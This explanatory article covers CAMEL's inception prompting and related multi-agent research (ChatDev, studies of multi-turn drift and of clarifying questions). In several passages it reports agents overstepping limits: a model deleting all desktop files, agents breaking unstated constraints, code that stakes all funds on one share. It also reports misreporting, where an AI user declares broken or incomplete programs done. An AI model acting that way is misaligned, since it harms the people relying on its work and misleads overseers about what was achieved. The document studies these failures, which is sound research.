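# Inception prompting: keeping cooperating language-model agents to a person's task

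## Background: language models that prompt each other

Inception prompting is a method for getting two or more AI agents to complete a task by talking to each other, without a person in the conversation. Each agent starts with written instructions that fix its role, the task and the rules for exchanging messages. The agents then prompt each other until one declares the task done. Li, Hammoud and three colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia introduced the method in *CAMEL* in March 2023. They wanted to guide agents to the end of a task "while maintaining consistency with human intentions".

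Both the method and most of its troubles come from the way chat models take in text.

### What a chat model reads

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To make a chat model, developers train it further on conversations, formatted as lists of messages labeled by source. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists the labels: "system" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for those from whoever built the application, "user" for those from the end user, "tool" for the output of other programs, and "assistant" for the model's own replies. The model learns to play only the assistant role.

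The context is all the text a model reads when it produces its next message. Anthropic's programming guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. In the standard arrangement, the model keeps nothing between messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the surrounding program therefore sends the entire conversation again each time, and that a programmer can write messages labelled "assistant" instead of using the model's own.

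Messages under the "user" label also don't have to come from a person. OpenAI describes the label as a catch-all for whatever a developer wants to supply, and notes that the model cannot determine whether there is an end user behind it. Inception prompting relies on this. A program takes one model's reply, pastes it into another model's context under the "user" label, and carries the answer back the same way. The two contexts are therefore mirror images, with each agent's replies appearing as user requests in the other's context.

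A system prompt is text placed before a conversation that tells a model how to behave throughout it. OpenAI now divides these instructions between the "system" and "developer" labels. It gives them more authority than user messages, and gives the model's own earlier replies no authority. The system prompt is especially important when two chat models converse, because both were trained to answer requests, but one now has to make them, and only its system prompt tells it to do so.

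Each new message adds text after the system prompt, so the prompt becomes a smaller share of what the model reads. Suppose the prompt has 300 words and each message has 150. After 40 messages, the most that Li and colleagues allowed, the prompt is 300 of 6,300 words, a little under 5%. Many of the other 6,000 words are also instructions.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in that context grows. Anthropic finds the effect in all models, though it is stronger in some, and describes the decline as gradual. One reason it gives is that a model must relate every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. Another is that training data contains more short texts than long ones. But recalling a fact is different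 from obeying a rule, and a model might well be able to recite an instruction that it has stopped following.

The cost of a conversation also grows faster than its length. To write message number *n*, a model reads the *n* − 1 messages before it, so a conversation of *n* messages requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 message readings: 190 for 20 messages, and 780 for 40. Doubling the length makes the conversation cost about four times as much, which is why Li and colleagues set a limit. A long conversation could also exceed the amount of text that their model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, could read at once. Some of Anthropic's models now accept a million tokens, so the starting prompt rarely has to be dropped, but the agents have more time to drift from the task in a long conversation.

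### Agents, turns and rounds

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Anthropic defines one as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop", where a tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search. *Further Details*, from the AI Agent Index survey of commercial agents, gives a stricter definition with four properties: the system works with little human oversight, pursues a high-level goal through subgoals, acts on the world through tools, and handles vague instructions and new tasks. The survey itself, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), cautions that it uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not a will of the system's own.

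The agents of 2023 were simpler than agents with tools. For Li and colleagues, an agent was a language model plus a system prompt that gave it a role. In their best-known example, one agent explains how to install some software libraries and lists the commands to type, but does not run them. Such agents can waste effort or produce a bad plan, but their mistakes do no further harm until somebody acts on them, whereas an agent with tools can delete a file itself.

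A turn is one message from one agent, and a round is one message from each agent. CAMEL's limit of 40 messages is therefore 20 rounds. Some researchers count a message and its reply as a single turn, so turn counts from different experiments may not be comparable.

### The problem CAMEL set out to solve

By early 2023 chat models could do complicated work, but only if a person kept steering them. Li and colleagues pointed out that this person has to read each reply, judge it against what they want, and write a precise next request. That takes time and often knowledge of the field. Their example is someone who knows nothing about trading but wants a program that trades shares. This person can state the goal but doesn't know what to ask for after the first request.

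CAMEL (Li et al., 2023) proposed having another language model guide the assistant in the person's place. The person supplies a rough idea ("develop a trading bot for the stock market") and names two roles, here a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate model call, the task specifier, turns the idea into a detailed task. The AI user, playing the stock trader, then plans the work, gives instructions one at a time and decides when the task is done. The AI assistant, playing the programmer, carries out the instructions.

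Having a model write the requests in a person's place rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model given the role of a stock trader has the knowledge the person lacks. This depends on capability, and models have become much more capable since gpt-3.5-turbo. The second is that the model will use this knowledge for what the person wanted, which greater capability does not ensure by itself. Someone who knows too little to write the follow-up requests probably also knows too little to notice a mistaken one when reading the transcript afterwards.

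Li and colleagues also used the method to produce conversations in bulk for study and for training other models. They had a model invent 50 roles for the AI assistant, 50 for the AI user and 10 tasks for every pairing, which gave 25,000 conversations. No person supplied the initial ideas for these conversations, so "human intentions" could only mean the general intention that the agents stay in their roles and finish the written task. This is much easier to check than whether a particular person got what they wanted.

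Two months later, *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) used the same prompts to study how groups of gpt-3.5-turbo agents cooperate and where they fail. The original code grew into an open-source library for building agents. Its tutorial, CAMEL-AI's *Develop Trading Bot with Role Playing*, still uses the trader and the programmer, and each step of the program runs one round between them. Some commercial products now also have models give work to other models. OpenAI (2026), for example, offers a trial version in which its GPT-6.1 Sol delegates parts of a job to subagents. Such products do not have to use CAMEL's method, but they also depend on one model acting on instructions that another model wrote.

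### The name

Li and colleagues call their method inception prompting because they do all of their prompt engineering (drafting and testing instructions for a model) before the conversation begins. The two agents then prompt each other in a loop until the conversation ends. The full set of starting prompts is called the inception prompt.

The name also alludes to Christopher Nolan's 2010 film *Inception*, in which a thief is hired to plant an idea in another man's mind. Li and colleagues open the account of their framework with a line from that thief, who calls an idea the most resilient parasite. The comparison slightly overstates the method's strength. In the film, a planted idea is meant to grow without further help, whereas a system prompt is text at the top of a lengthening context, and how well the agents keep following it has to be measured.

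### How it differs from other ways of directing a model

In ordinary prompting, a person writes every prompt and can correct the model when a reply goes off course. People do this so routinely that they hardly notice how much they rely on it. In inception prompting, the AI user has to make these corrections, but it may also go off course.

Chain-of-thought prompting has a single model write out its reasoning before it answers. Many newer models do this without being prompted to, and OpenAI's can keep the reasoning hidden from the end user. Because only one model is involved, it doesn't have to keep to a role while talking with a partner or agree with one on when to stop. Chain-of-thought prompting combines easily with conversation between agents, since each agent can reason privately before it sends a message.

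Training changes a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the effect carries over into every later conversation. An inception prompt leaves the weights unchanged and works only while it is in the context. This makes the method cheap and open to anyone who can write clear instructions. But the prompt relies on the ability to follow instructions that the model has already gained from training, so wording that keeps one model on task may fail with another. The resulting conversations can also be used for training. Li and colleagues used theirs to train LLaMA, a small model from Meta.

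Developers have partly moved away from trying to get everything right in the starting prompt. Anthropic now distinguishes writing a prompt once from "context engineering", which means deciding before each step what the model should read. Its newer models also accept system messages mid-conversation, with the same authority as the original. Some starting prompts have also become shorter. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for its more advanced models. This suggests that such models need fewer written rules when they work for a person, but it is weaker evidence about two models working together without a person.

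### What can slip

The agents receive their initial instructions only once, and these are meant to control several things, such as the agents' roles and their task. Many turns later, the agents may still follow some of these instructions but not others. For example, an AI user may stay in its role to the end and give well-formed instructions, but for a product that the person never wanted.

The person's intention can be lost before the agents exchange any messages, as in OpenAI's example of a model that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. An agent can lose its role through role flipping, where the AI assistant starts giving instructions and the AI user starts following them, or through echoing, where an agent drops its assigned identity and speaks or decides as its partner would. An agent can also keep its role but follow its other instructions less closely as the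 conversation grows, which researchers call instruction drift. One thing CAMEL's instructions forbid is the flake reply, a message that promises action ("I will...") but doesn't deliver it. In goal drift, an agent comes to pursue a different aim from the one it was given. The conversation can also fail to end, so the method needs a termination condition, a rule in the prompt or the surrounding program that ends it. Li and colleagues found that without one, two agents might go on thanking each other and saying goodbye indefinitely.

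## What the inception prompt says and how the conversation runs

CAMEL's inception prompt consists of three texts, one each for the task specifier, the AI assistant and the AI user. Li and colleagues wrote them as templates with gaps for the two roles, the task and a word limit, so they could reuse the wording for every conversation in their "AI Society" dataset. Many lines forbid mistakes that the agents had made in earlier trials.

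### The three prompts

The task specifier runs once, before the other two agents are created. Its prompt contains the person's idea, both roles, and instructions to write a more specific version of the task within the word limit, to "be creative and imaginative", and to add nothing else. The program copies the reply into the other two prompts, so a polite opening such as "Sure, here is a task" would become part of the task. For the trading bot, the model specified a program that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trades on the results. The other two agents receive this text instead of the person's own words.

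The AI assistant's system prompt starts with the roles: "Never forget you are a" Python programmer "and I am a" stock trader. The next commands are "Never flip roles!" and "Never instruct me!", which Li and colleagues added after seeing role flipping in their trials. The lines after that state that the two agents "share a common interest" in completing the task, and give the task with a reminder never to forget it.

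The prompt also limits the AI user to one instruction at a time. Li and colleagues don't explain this rule, but it may help because the AI user can change course after every answer, and because each instruction gets exactly one solution, which makes the pairs convenient for training a model.

The assistant must also decline an instruction "honestly", and explain why, if it can't carry it out for physical, moral or legal reasons or because it lacks the ability. According to Li and colleagues, this rule prohibits harmful, false, illegal and misleading information. A sentence in a prompt can't guarantee that, since the model still has to recognize when to refuse. The rule also fits awkwardly with the required reply format. Until the task is complete, every reply should start with "Solution:", and the template has no form for a refusal.

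The format rules are meant to prevent flake replies. After "Solution:", the assistant has to write something specific, with examples and ways to carry it out, which makes it harder to reply with only a promise. It must then end with "Next request", so that the AI user has something to respond to. When Li and colleagues removed the fixed opening and ending from the prompt, flake replies became more common, but more conversations reached their proper end and fewer broke off because the assistant had started to give instructions. The format therefore seems to reduce flake replies while making the assistant more likely to start giving instructions.

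The AI user's prompt has most of the same lines, with the roles swapped. It differs mainly because the AI user directs the work. The AI user may write only an "Instruction:" followed by an "Input:", which is either material the assistant needs or the word "None". Li and colleagues chose this layout because it matches the usual structure of instruction-following training data, so it was designed at least partly for their dataset. It also discourages the AI user from chatting or solving the task itself.

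The input line works less well when the AI user has nothing to put there. LangChain's *CAMEL Role-Playing Autonomous Cooperative Agents* reimplements the method in a software library for building applications on language models. In its example, the AI user asks the assistant to load old share prices but has no file to give it, so it writes "The path to the CSV file" as the input instead of an actual path. The assistant makes up a path and continues.

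According to the remaining lines of its prompt, the AI user should give instructions rather than ask questions, and continue until it thinks the task is complete. It must then reply with a single code word that marks the task as done, and it must never use this word unless the assistant's responses have solved the task. Only the AI user's prompt contains the code word. The assistant can decline an instruction, but it has no agreed way to end the conversation, even if it recognizes before the AI user does that the work is finished or hopeless.

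Li and colleagues found that questions from the assistant could contribute to role flipping and concluded that the assistant should avoid them. The AI Society template still doesn't forbid questions, but LangChain's version of the prompt does. LangChain's version also requires declarative sentences in the simple present tense, probably because a flake reply usually starts with "I will". These rules should make the conversation more orderly, but they also force an assistant with a vague instruction to guess what the AI user meant.

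### Who "I" and "you" are

Li and colleagues wrote each system prompt in the voice of the other agent. In the AI assistant's prompt, "I" is the stock trader and "you" is the programmer, and the AI user's prompt swaps the two. Developers more often write system prompts in their own voice and refer to the user in the third person.

Li and colleagues give no reason for the choice, but it keeps the pronouns consistent. The AI assistant reads about "my instruction" in its system prompt and then receives an actual instruction from the trader, so both seem to come from the same speaker. This style also makes it easy to include rules for both sides. For example, the assistant's prompt includes the line "I must give you one instruction at a time", which is a rule for the AI user. The assistant can't enforce it, but the line prepares it for the kind of message it will receive.

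The speaker labels are reversed too. In LangChain's code, each agent keeps a list of messages that starts with its own system prompt. It labels its partner's messages as human and its own as AI.

The conversation also needs an opening message, because a chat model usually responds only to a message. In CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.societies.role_playing*, the program sends the AI user a fixed text in the assistant's name: "Now start to give me instructions one by one." The assistant never sees this message. LangChain instead repeats each agent's whole system prompt in its opening message, so both agents receive their rules twice before the work starts.

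In CAMEL's own library, the two agents see the following:

| Text | Label in the AI user's context | Label in the AI assistant's context |
|---|---|---|
| AI user's system prompt | system | absent |
| AI assistant's system prompt | absent | system |
| Opening message | user | absent |
| Each instruction | assistant | user |
| Each solution | user | assistant |

This arrangement fits the AI assistant's role better than the AI user's. The AI user is supposed to give the instructions, yet it receives the assistant's messages, which end in "Next request", as if they came from a user.

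### The message loop

Li and colleagues describe the conversation with a few short equations. Let *M*ₜ be all the instructions and solutions up to round *t*. In the next round, the AI user *U* reads these messages and writes an instruction:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ)

The AI assistant *A* reads the same messages plus the new instruction, and writes a solution:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁)

The program then adds both to the record:

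*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {(*I*ₜ₊₁, *S*ₜ₊₁)}

The loop repeats until the AI user sends the code word or the surrounding program stops the conversation. Strictly speaking, *M* is a list rather than a set because message order matters.

The system prompts don't appear in these equations because they are already part of *U* and *A*. In the experiments, both agents ran on the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo. If *F* stands for this model, *P*ᵤ for the AI user's system prompt and *P*ₐ for the AI assistant's, the two steps become:

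*I*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*P*ᵤ, *M*ₜ)

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*P*ₐ, *M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁)

*M* has a time index and grows with every round, while the system prompts *P*ᵤ and *P*ₐ have no index and enter every step in the same words and at the same place. If the agents discover in round five that the task depends on a service that has shut down, their messages about it go into *M*, but the task in both system prompts still requires the service.

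As *M* grows, each system prompt competes with more text, though some of that text supports it. After ten rounds, the assistant's context contains ten of its own replies, which serve as examples of the correct format if they all start with "Solution:". Mistakes can persist in the same way. If the assistant once gives an instruction and the AI user follows it, that exchange stays in *M*, and both agents will read it as an example of how they talk to each other.

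### Two rounds of the trading bot

In the trading-bot conversation, the AI user starts with only its system prompt and the opening message. Playing the stock trader, it tells the programmer to install the Python libraries for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and stock trading. It gives "None" as the input for this instruction.

The AI assistant receives its own system prompt and this instruction. After the required "Solution:", it lists several libraries, including tweepy for access to Twitter, textblob for sentiment analysis and yfinance for share prices from Yahoo Finance, and gives the commands to install them. It ends with "Next request", and the program records the first pair of messages as *M*₀.

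The instruction didn't mention Twitter or any other social network. The assistant most likely chose tweepy because the task in its system prompt involves monitoring social media. The starting prompt gives both agents the same description of the task, so the AI user can give a short instruction without the background.

In the second round, the AI user reads its system prompt, the opening message and the first pair. It asks the assistant to import the libraries, again with no input. The assistant reads its prompt, the first pair and the new instruction, then writes the import statements and asks for the next request. *M*₁ contains four messages.

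The AI user moved on without asking whether the installation had worked. It couldn't have found out, since neither agent had run anything. The conversation continued this way for another twelve rounds, and the AI user mostly requested one function (a named piece of a program) at a time. The assistant left out "Next request" twice, but the AI user carried on. The AI user then declared the task done.

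The code has a serious error, however. The AI user requested one function to decide whether to buy or sell and another to send the order to a broker, but the assistant gave both the same name. In Python, the later definition replaces the earlier one, so a program combining all the pieces would crash when it first tried to decide on a trade. The agents kept to their roles and mostly to the format, but they didn't produce a working program.

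LangChain started with the same idea, the same two roles and nearly the same prompts, but its task specifier proposed a bot for swing trading, which tries to profit from price movements over days or weeks, and didn't mention social media. The difference is unsurprising, because LangChain set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 1.0 for the specifier. It used 0.2 for the two agents, so most of the deliberate variety came from the step that defined the task.

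That conversation also ended with the AI user declaring success. The task was to monitor stocks and help a trader place orders with stop losses (prices at which to sell a losing share) and profit targets. The finished script reads old prices from a file, marks when to buy or sell, and draws charts. It uses the stop loss and profit target only to calculate the profit or loss on past trades. It does not follow live prices or place orders.

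### ChatDev: a new prompt for each subtask

In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) adopted inception prompting by name for a system in which agents design, write and test software together. The system's code includes an adapted copy of CAMEL-AI's *camel/agents/role_playing.py* (2023), the file that runs CAMEL's conversations. Like CAMEL's developers, Qian and colleagues were concerned about agents flipping roles, repeating instructions or giving empty replies.

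The person gives ChatDev a short request, such as "develop a Gomoku game" (a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row). ChatDev then takes its agents through design, coding and testing phases. Coding consists of writing the program and then completing it, and testing consists of reviewing the code and then running it. For each subtask, ChatDev creates two agents, an instructor and an assistant. During code review, for example, a reviewer who is good at spotting endless loops may instruct a programmer.

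Both agents get a new system prompt at the start of each subtask. The prompts cover the subtask's aims, the two roles, the available tools, the rules of the conversation and the conditions for ending it. As in CAMEL, the two prompts are mostly symmetrical, and nobody adds to them once the agents start talking. CAMEL's AI user has to plan the whole job, but Qian and colleagues fixed the order of the subtasks in advance, so their instructor only has to lead the conversation to the end of the current subtask.

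Qian and colleagues also limited how much of the conversation the agents can read. Within a phase, the agents see their earlier exchanges, which the researchers call short-term memory. When the phase ends, the program extracts the solution, such as a design or a piece of code, and discards the discussion. The next phase starts with a new prompt and the solutions from all earlier phases. The researchers did this partly because models could read only a limited amount of text, and partly to avoid overloading the agents with information they didn't need.

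In the earlier example of a 300-word prompt and 150-word messages, the prompt made up less than 5% of the text after 40 messages. If the agents split the same work into five separate conversations of eight messages each, the prompt still makes up 20% of the text at the end of each one, though solutions carried over from earlier work would lower this share somewhat. The total number of times the agents read a message also falls from 780 to 140.

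The method has drawbacks. A solution rarely records everything the agents considered. If a designer and a programmer reject a library because it is too slow, but pass on only the finished design, the next pair may well choose that library. A mistake in a solution also reaches the next pair without the discussion that might have exposed it. Finally, the method requires a job whose steps are known beforehand. Software development has a conventional order of work, but many tasks that people might give two agents do not.

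ChatDev also handles questions differently from CAMEL. Qian and colleagues noticed that models often wrote incomplete or unusable code when their instructions were vague, so they encouraged the assistant to ask for details before answering, such as the exact name of an outside library and the part of it the code should use. The instructor replies, and the assistant then gives its solution. Qian and colleagues describe this as a deliberate "role reversal".

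The assistant's questions in ChatDev are close to the behavior that Li and colleagues were trying to avoid in CAMEL, but they serve the instruction the assistant has just received, and it is still expected to deliver a solution afterwards. In the failure that worried Li and colleagues, the assistant takes over the direction of the work and doesn't give it back. A rule against all questions removes both kinds of exchange, while allowing questions for a stated purpose preserves the useful kind but depends on the model to respect the limit.

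### CAMEL's role-playing class in 2026

CAMEL's current library still contains the original method as RolePlaying, a class (a reusable piece of code) that lets a programmer set up the two agents by supplying their roles and a task. CAMEL-AI's *Camel.prompts.ai society* lists the same three prompts, and the AI Society template remains the default.

The wording of the two system prompts has barely changed in a later copy of the prompt file, CAMEL-AI's *ai society*. Headings now label them as the rules of the assistant and of the user. The assistant must now explain its solutions and make them "very specific", with detailed examples and lists. The commands about roles, the refusal rule, "Next request" and the code word remain.

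The options around the prompts have changed more. According to CAMEL-AI's *Camel.societies.role playing*, the class uses the task specifier by default, but a programmer can turn it off and give the agents the person's own words. A task planner, off by default, divides the task into steps and adds them to the task description, so both agents start with the same plan. A critic, which can be a model or a person, is also off by default.

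Programmers can now choose a different model for each agent, such as a strong one to direct the work and a cheaper one to carry it out. They can set the language of the conversation, write their own opening message, or send a signal that stops the agents. They can also copy a session, give the copy a new task and decide whether it keeps the old conversation. This is the closest the class comes to renewing the starting prompt, but the agents can't do it themselves; a programmer or another program has to.

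The class also accepts ready-made agents, so a programmer can use an existing assistant with its own tools and instructions in place of the one the class would create. Such an agent presumably keeps its original system prompt. If that prompt lacks CAMEL's rules, the two agents may follow different rules for their conversation.

In *Societies*, their guide to this part of the library, CAMEL-AI's developers promise "zero-role-flip" collaboration and a "system-enforced structure" for every message. The published source code, from a somewhat earlier version, supports only part of this. It fixes the order of messages by running the AI user and then the assistant in each round, but it doesn't check whether a reply starts with "Solution:" or whether the assistant has given an instruction. In 2023, Li and colleagues ended a conversation when the assistant gave an instruction. A programmer using the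 class would have to add that check or rely on the models to obey the prompt.

The programmer also has to decide how long the agents may talk. The example program in CAMEL-AI's guide allows 50 rounds, or up to 100 messages, which is two and a half times the limit in the original experiments. CAMEL-AI's trading-bot tutorial allows only 10 rounds. A programmer can also use a role-playing pair as one worker in a larger team of agents, and CAMEL-AI's default limit is then 20 turns. The pair receives its task from the larger system, and the person's original request may be several steps away.

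## From a person's intention to the agents' task

Inception prompting is meant to keep agents consistent with a person's intentions, but neither agent has direct access to those intentions. Several steps lie between what the person wants and what the AI user asks for, and part of the intention can be lost at each one.

### Intention, idea, task and instruction

The intention is what the person wants, including things they haven't thought to mention. The idea is the short text they type. The task specifier expands it into the specified task, and the AI user gives the instructions. In the trading-bot example, the four look like this:

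| | Who produces it | Trading-bot example | Do the two agents read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person | Unknown | No |
| Idea | The person | A trading bot for the stock market | No |
| Specified task | The task specifier | A bot that trades on social-media sentiment | Yes, in both system prompts |
| Instructions | The AI user | Install the necessary libraries | Yes, as the conversation proceeds |

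An inception prompt can hold the agents only to the specified task. Its instruction never to forget "our task" refers to the text of that task, and the AI user may declare success only when the assistant has solved it. The prompt can't hold the agents to the person's original idea or intention, because the program doesn't pass on the idea and nobody wrote down the intention. The AI user decides the content of its instructions during the conversation, using a format set by the prompt.

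If *W* is the intention, *D* the idea, *T* the specified task and *I* the instructions, the order is:

*W* → *D* → *T* → *I*

Each step receives the person's intention only through the output of the previous step. Suppose one person wants to play with $100 and another wants to protect a pension, and both type the same idea. The agents have no information that distinguishes the two people, so a program would suit both only by luck.

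Li and colleagues added the task specifier because agents usually need a concrete task, which a person without expertise may struggle to write. They call it an "enhanced imagination module". The idea for the trading bot left open what should trigger a trade, whether the program should trade without approval, and how much money it could risk. The specifier's version used social-media sentiment as the trigger and had the program trade automatically, but didn't mention risk.

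The assistant later filled that gap in its code. When the sentiment score rises above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, the program spends all the available money on a single company's shares. Neither the specified task nor the AI user's instruction included this rule. The program the agents delivered was broken, but a working one would be worse for a cautious person because it would take this risk with their money.

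The specifier can still be useful. Some people have no detailed intention beyond the idea they type, and someone who is curious about trading bots may be happy with one that reads social media. A capable model can also add details that most people would want, such as a limit on losses, but this works only for common preferences. CAMEL's current library lets people turn the specifier off. The agents then receive the person's own words, and the AI user and the assistant answer the open questions during the conversation.

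### A stated requirement that ChatDev missed

Agents sometimes miss a requirement even when the person states it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word that changes daily. ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed list of words. That isn't clearly a mistake, since the original game also takes its answers from a list. They then asked explicitly for a game without a fixed word bank that picks a new word at random each day. ChatDev again wrote a program with a fixed list, and this one had new errors.

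Cemri and colleagues blame how ChatDev interprets requests, rather than how the request was worded. They argue that a well-designed system should be able to work from a short, clear statement of a high-level goal. In a separate test with the same underlying model, they added a step that checked the program against its high-level objective, and task success improved by 15.6%. This supports their view that system design matters, but the Wordle case alone isn't enough to establish the cause. The model may have learned from many example programs that word games come with word lists.

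Qian and colleagues found that ChatDev's agents also often proposed features the person hadn't requested, such as a graphical interface or a harder level of a game. The researchers see this as a possible benefit, and it may well be one. When requests were vague, the agents also did too little. A loosely described Snake game came out very basic, and an information management system might use fixed placeholder values instead of a database. Qian and colleagues conclude that people need to define their requirements in detail, which is the work that CAMEL was meant to spare them.

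### Whether the assistant should ask

A human programmer who received the trading-bot task would probably ask how much money the program could risk. CAMEL discourages the assistant from asking because questions can lead to role flipping. Another argument for this rule, which Li and colleagues don't make, is that the AI user would have to invent an answer about risk. It reads the same task description as the assistant, so it knows no more about the person's intention.

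But an assistant that can't ask questions has to invent the answers, and it puts them in the code without telling anyone. Asking at least records the choice in the transcript, where the person can find it. Many questions are also technical ones that another agent can answer well.

For technical questions like these, ChatDev uses a temporary role reversal that Qian and colleagues call communicative dehallucination. "Hallucination" usually means false or invented model output, but here it means code that is incomplete, doesn't run or doesn't meet the requirements.

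Qian and colleagues write the ordinary exchange between the instructor *I* and the assistant *A* as a loop:

⟨*I* → *A*, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩↻

The straight arrow means "instructs", the wavy arrow means "responds to", and the circular arrow means that the exchange repeats. Their method puts a second loop inside the first:

⟨*I* → *A*, ⟨*A* → *I*, *I* ⇝ *A*⟩↻, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩↻

In the inner loop, the assistant asks for one concrete missing detail at a time, and the instructor supplies it, until the assistant needs no more. The assistant then delivers its solution, and the outer loop continues with the next instruction. ChatDev uses this method only while its agents complete, review and test the code, not in the design phase, when they decide what kind of program to make and a misunderstanding of the person's wishes would matter most.

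Qian and colleagues tested the method by removing it. The share of programs without unfinished placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%, and the share that ran fell from 88% to 84%. Consistency, their measure of how closely the code matches the request, hardly changed, going from 0.802 to 0.798. They calculated it by turning the request and the code into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the two. The measure is coarse, and a Wordle program with a forbidden word list would probably score about as well as one without. The questions therefore helped the agents finish the code, but there is little sign that they brought it closer to what the person had asked for.

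The assistant's questions go to the instructor, not to the person. The instructor can name a suitable library, but if the assistant asks about a preference that the person's request doesn't mention, the instructor can only guess. The assistant then receives that guess as an instruction.

### Requirements that arrive piecemeal

Answers to questions also arrive after the work has started, and language models handle late information badly. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in May 2025. They split the complete instructions for each task into small pieces, or "shards". For example, a request to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 became a request for a 35-minute playlist, followed by messages that named the artists and then the times. A model simulated the person and revealed at most one shard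 per message.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of tasks, including programming and arithmetic. On average, the models performed 39% worse than with the complete instruction. When the researchers put all the shards into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the information over several turns rather than from rewording it.

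Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, which is close to a model's best, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

*U* = *P*₉₀ − *P*₁₀

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but the same instruction might produce a good result in one run and a very poor one in the next.

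The main reason seems to be that models answer too soon. They fill the gaps with assumptions, produce a full solution, and then rely on it even when later messages show that it was wrong. Warning the models in the system prompt that requirements would arrive gradually improved performance by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier requirements in every message improved it by 15–20%, though the models still did worse than with a complete instruction. The small effect of the warning is discouraging for inception prompting, which relies on warnings of this kind in the starting prompt.

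The results also support using a task specifier, because it gives both agents one full description before they start, and models do best under that condition. However, a model made up the details that the person left out. Laban and colleagues advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to collect all their requirements into one instruction and start again. A developer could apply the same idea to inception prompting by having the task specifier question the person first and write the answers into the task. The two agents would then get a complete description that also reflected the person's wishes.

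The experiment used simulated people and tasks with checkable answers, and Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse. Its models are also old now. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer ones in conversations where the simulated person revealed details gradually, changed some of them and switched between related tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on simple arithmetic problems fell from 99% to 80.5%, slightly worse than the older GPT 5.1's 82%. In programming, the newer models did much better. GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%, while GPT 5.1 used up its allowance of tool calls and solved nothing.

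New requirements can also break work that was already correct. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs from requirements given over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the programs lost some behavior that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. CAMEL's AI user also asks for a program piece by piece, so its agents may have the same problem even if every instruction is sensible.

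### When agents ask for clarification

Recent experiments suggest that agents don't ask often enough, and that they are least likely to ask about the things a person is most likely to leave out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting a folder's access permissions, and made some of the instructions ambiguous or incomplete by removing information about the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent was not allowed to do). They then judged the agents against the original task, including any rules they had removed.

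The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that manages its context and tools. When information was missing altogether, the average results were:

| Missing information | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered the agents' questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
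| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Without the constraints, the agents finished as many tasks as before, but every run that finished had broken a rule, and a person who looked only at the finished work would have seen nothing wrong. The agents hadn't disobeyed anyone, since nobody had told them the rules. Huang and colleagues had also made forbidden tools easy to reach, so these agents broke more rules than they would in most ordinary work. Still, the result shows more clearly than the trading bot example that agents can obey a written task without serving the intention behind it.

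Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column is an estimate. Let *J* be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, let *C* be 1 if the agent asked a question, and let *F* be the same system's success rate on that task with full instructions. The estimate is the average of:

(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

A run without a question keeps its result, and a run with a question gets the success rate of a fully informed agent. This generously assumes that one question brings out everything that is missing. Even so, questions would hardly have helped with missing constraints, because the agents seldom asked about them. An agent can tell when its goal is missing, but a task that lacks a constraint still looks complete to it.

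How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Agents using NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with unclear instructions, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. The choice of model made less difference. Developers can therefore get agents to ask more often without waiting for better models, but CAMEL's rules discourage asking.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. They then trained a small model by rewarding questions whose replies made the correct answer more probable, and used a separate reward or penalty to teach it which queries needed a question. The trained model did better than larger ones on three sets of factual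 questions. But this kind of training requires examples with known correct answers, which usually don't exist for a person's unstated wishes.

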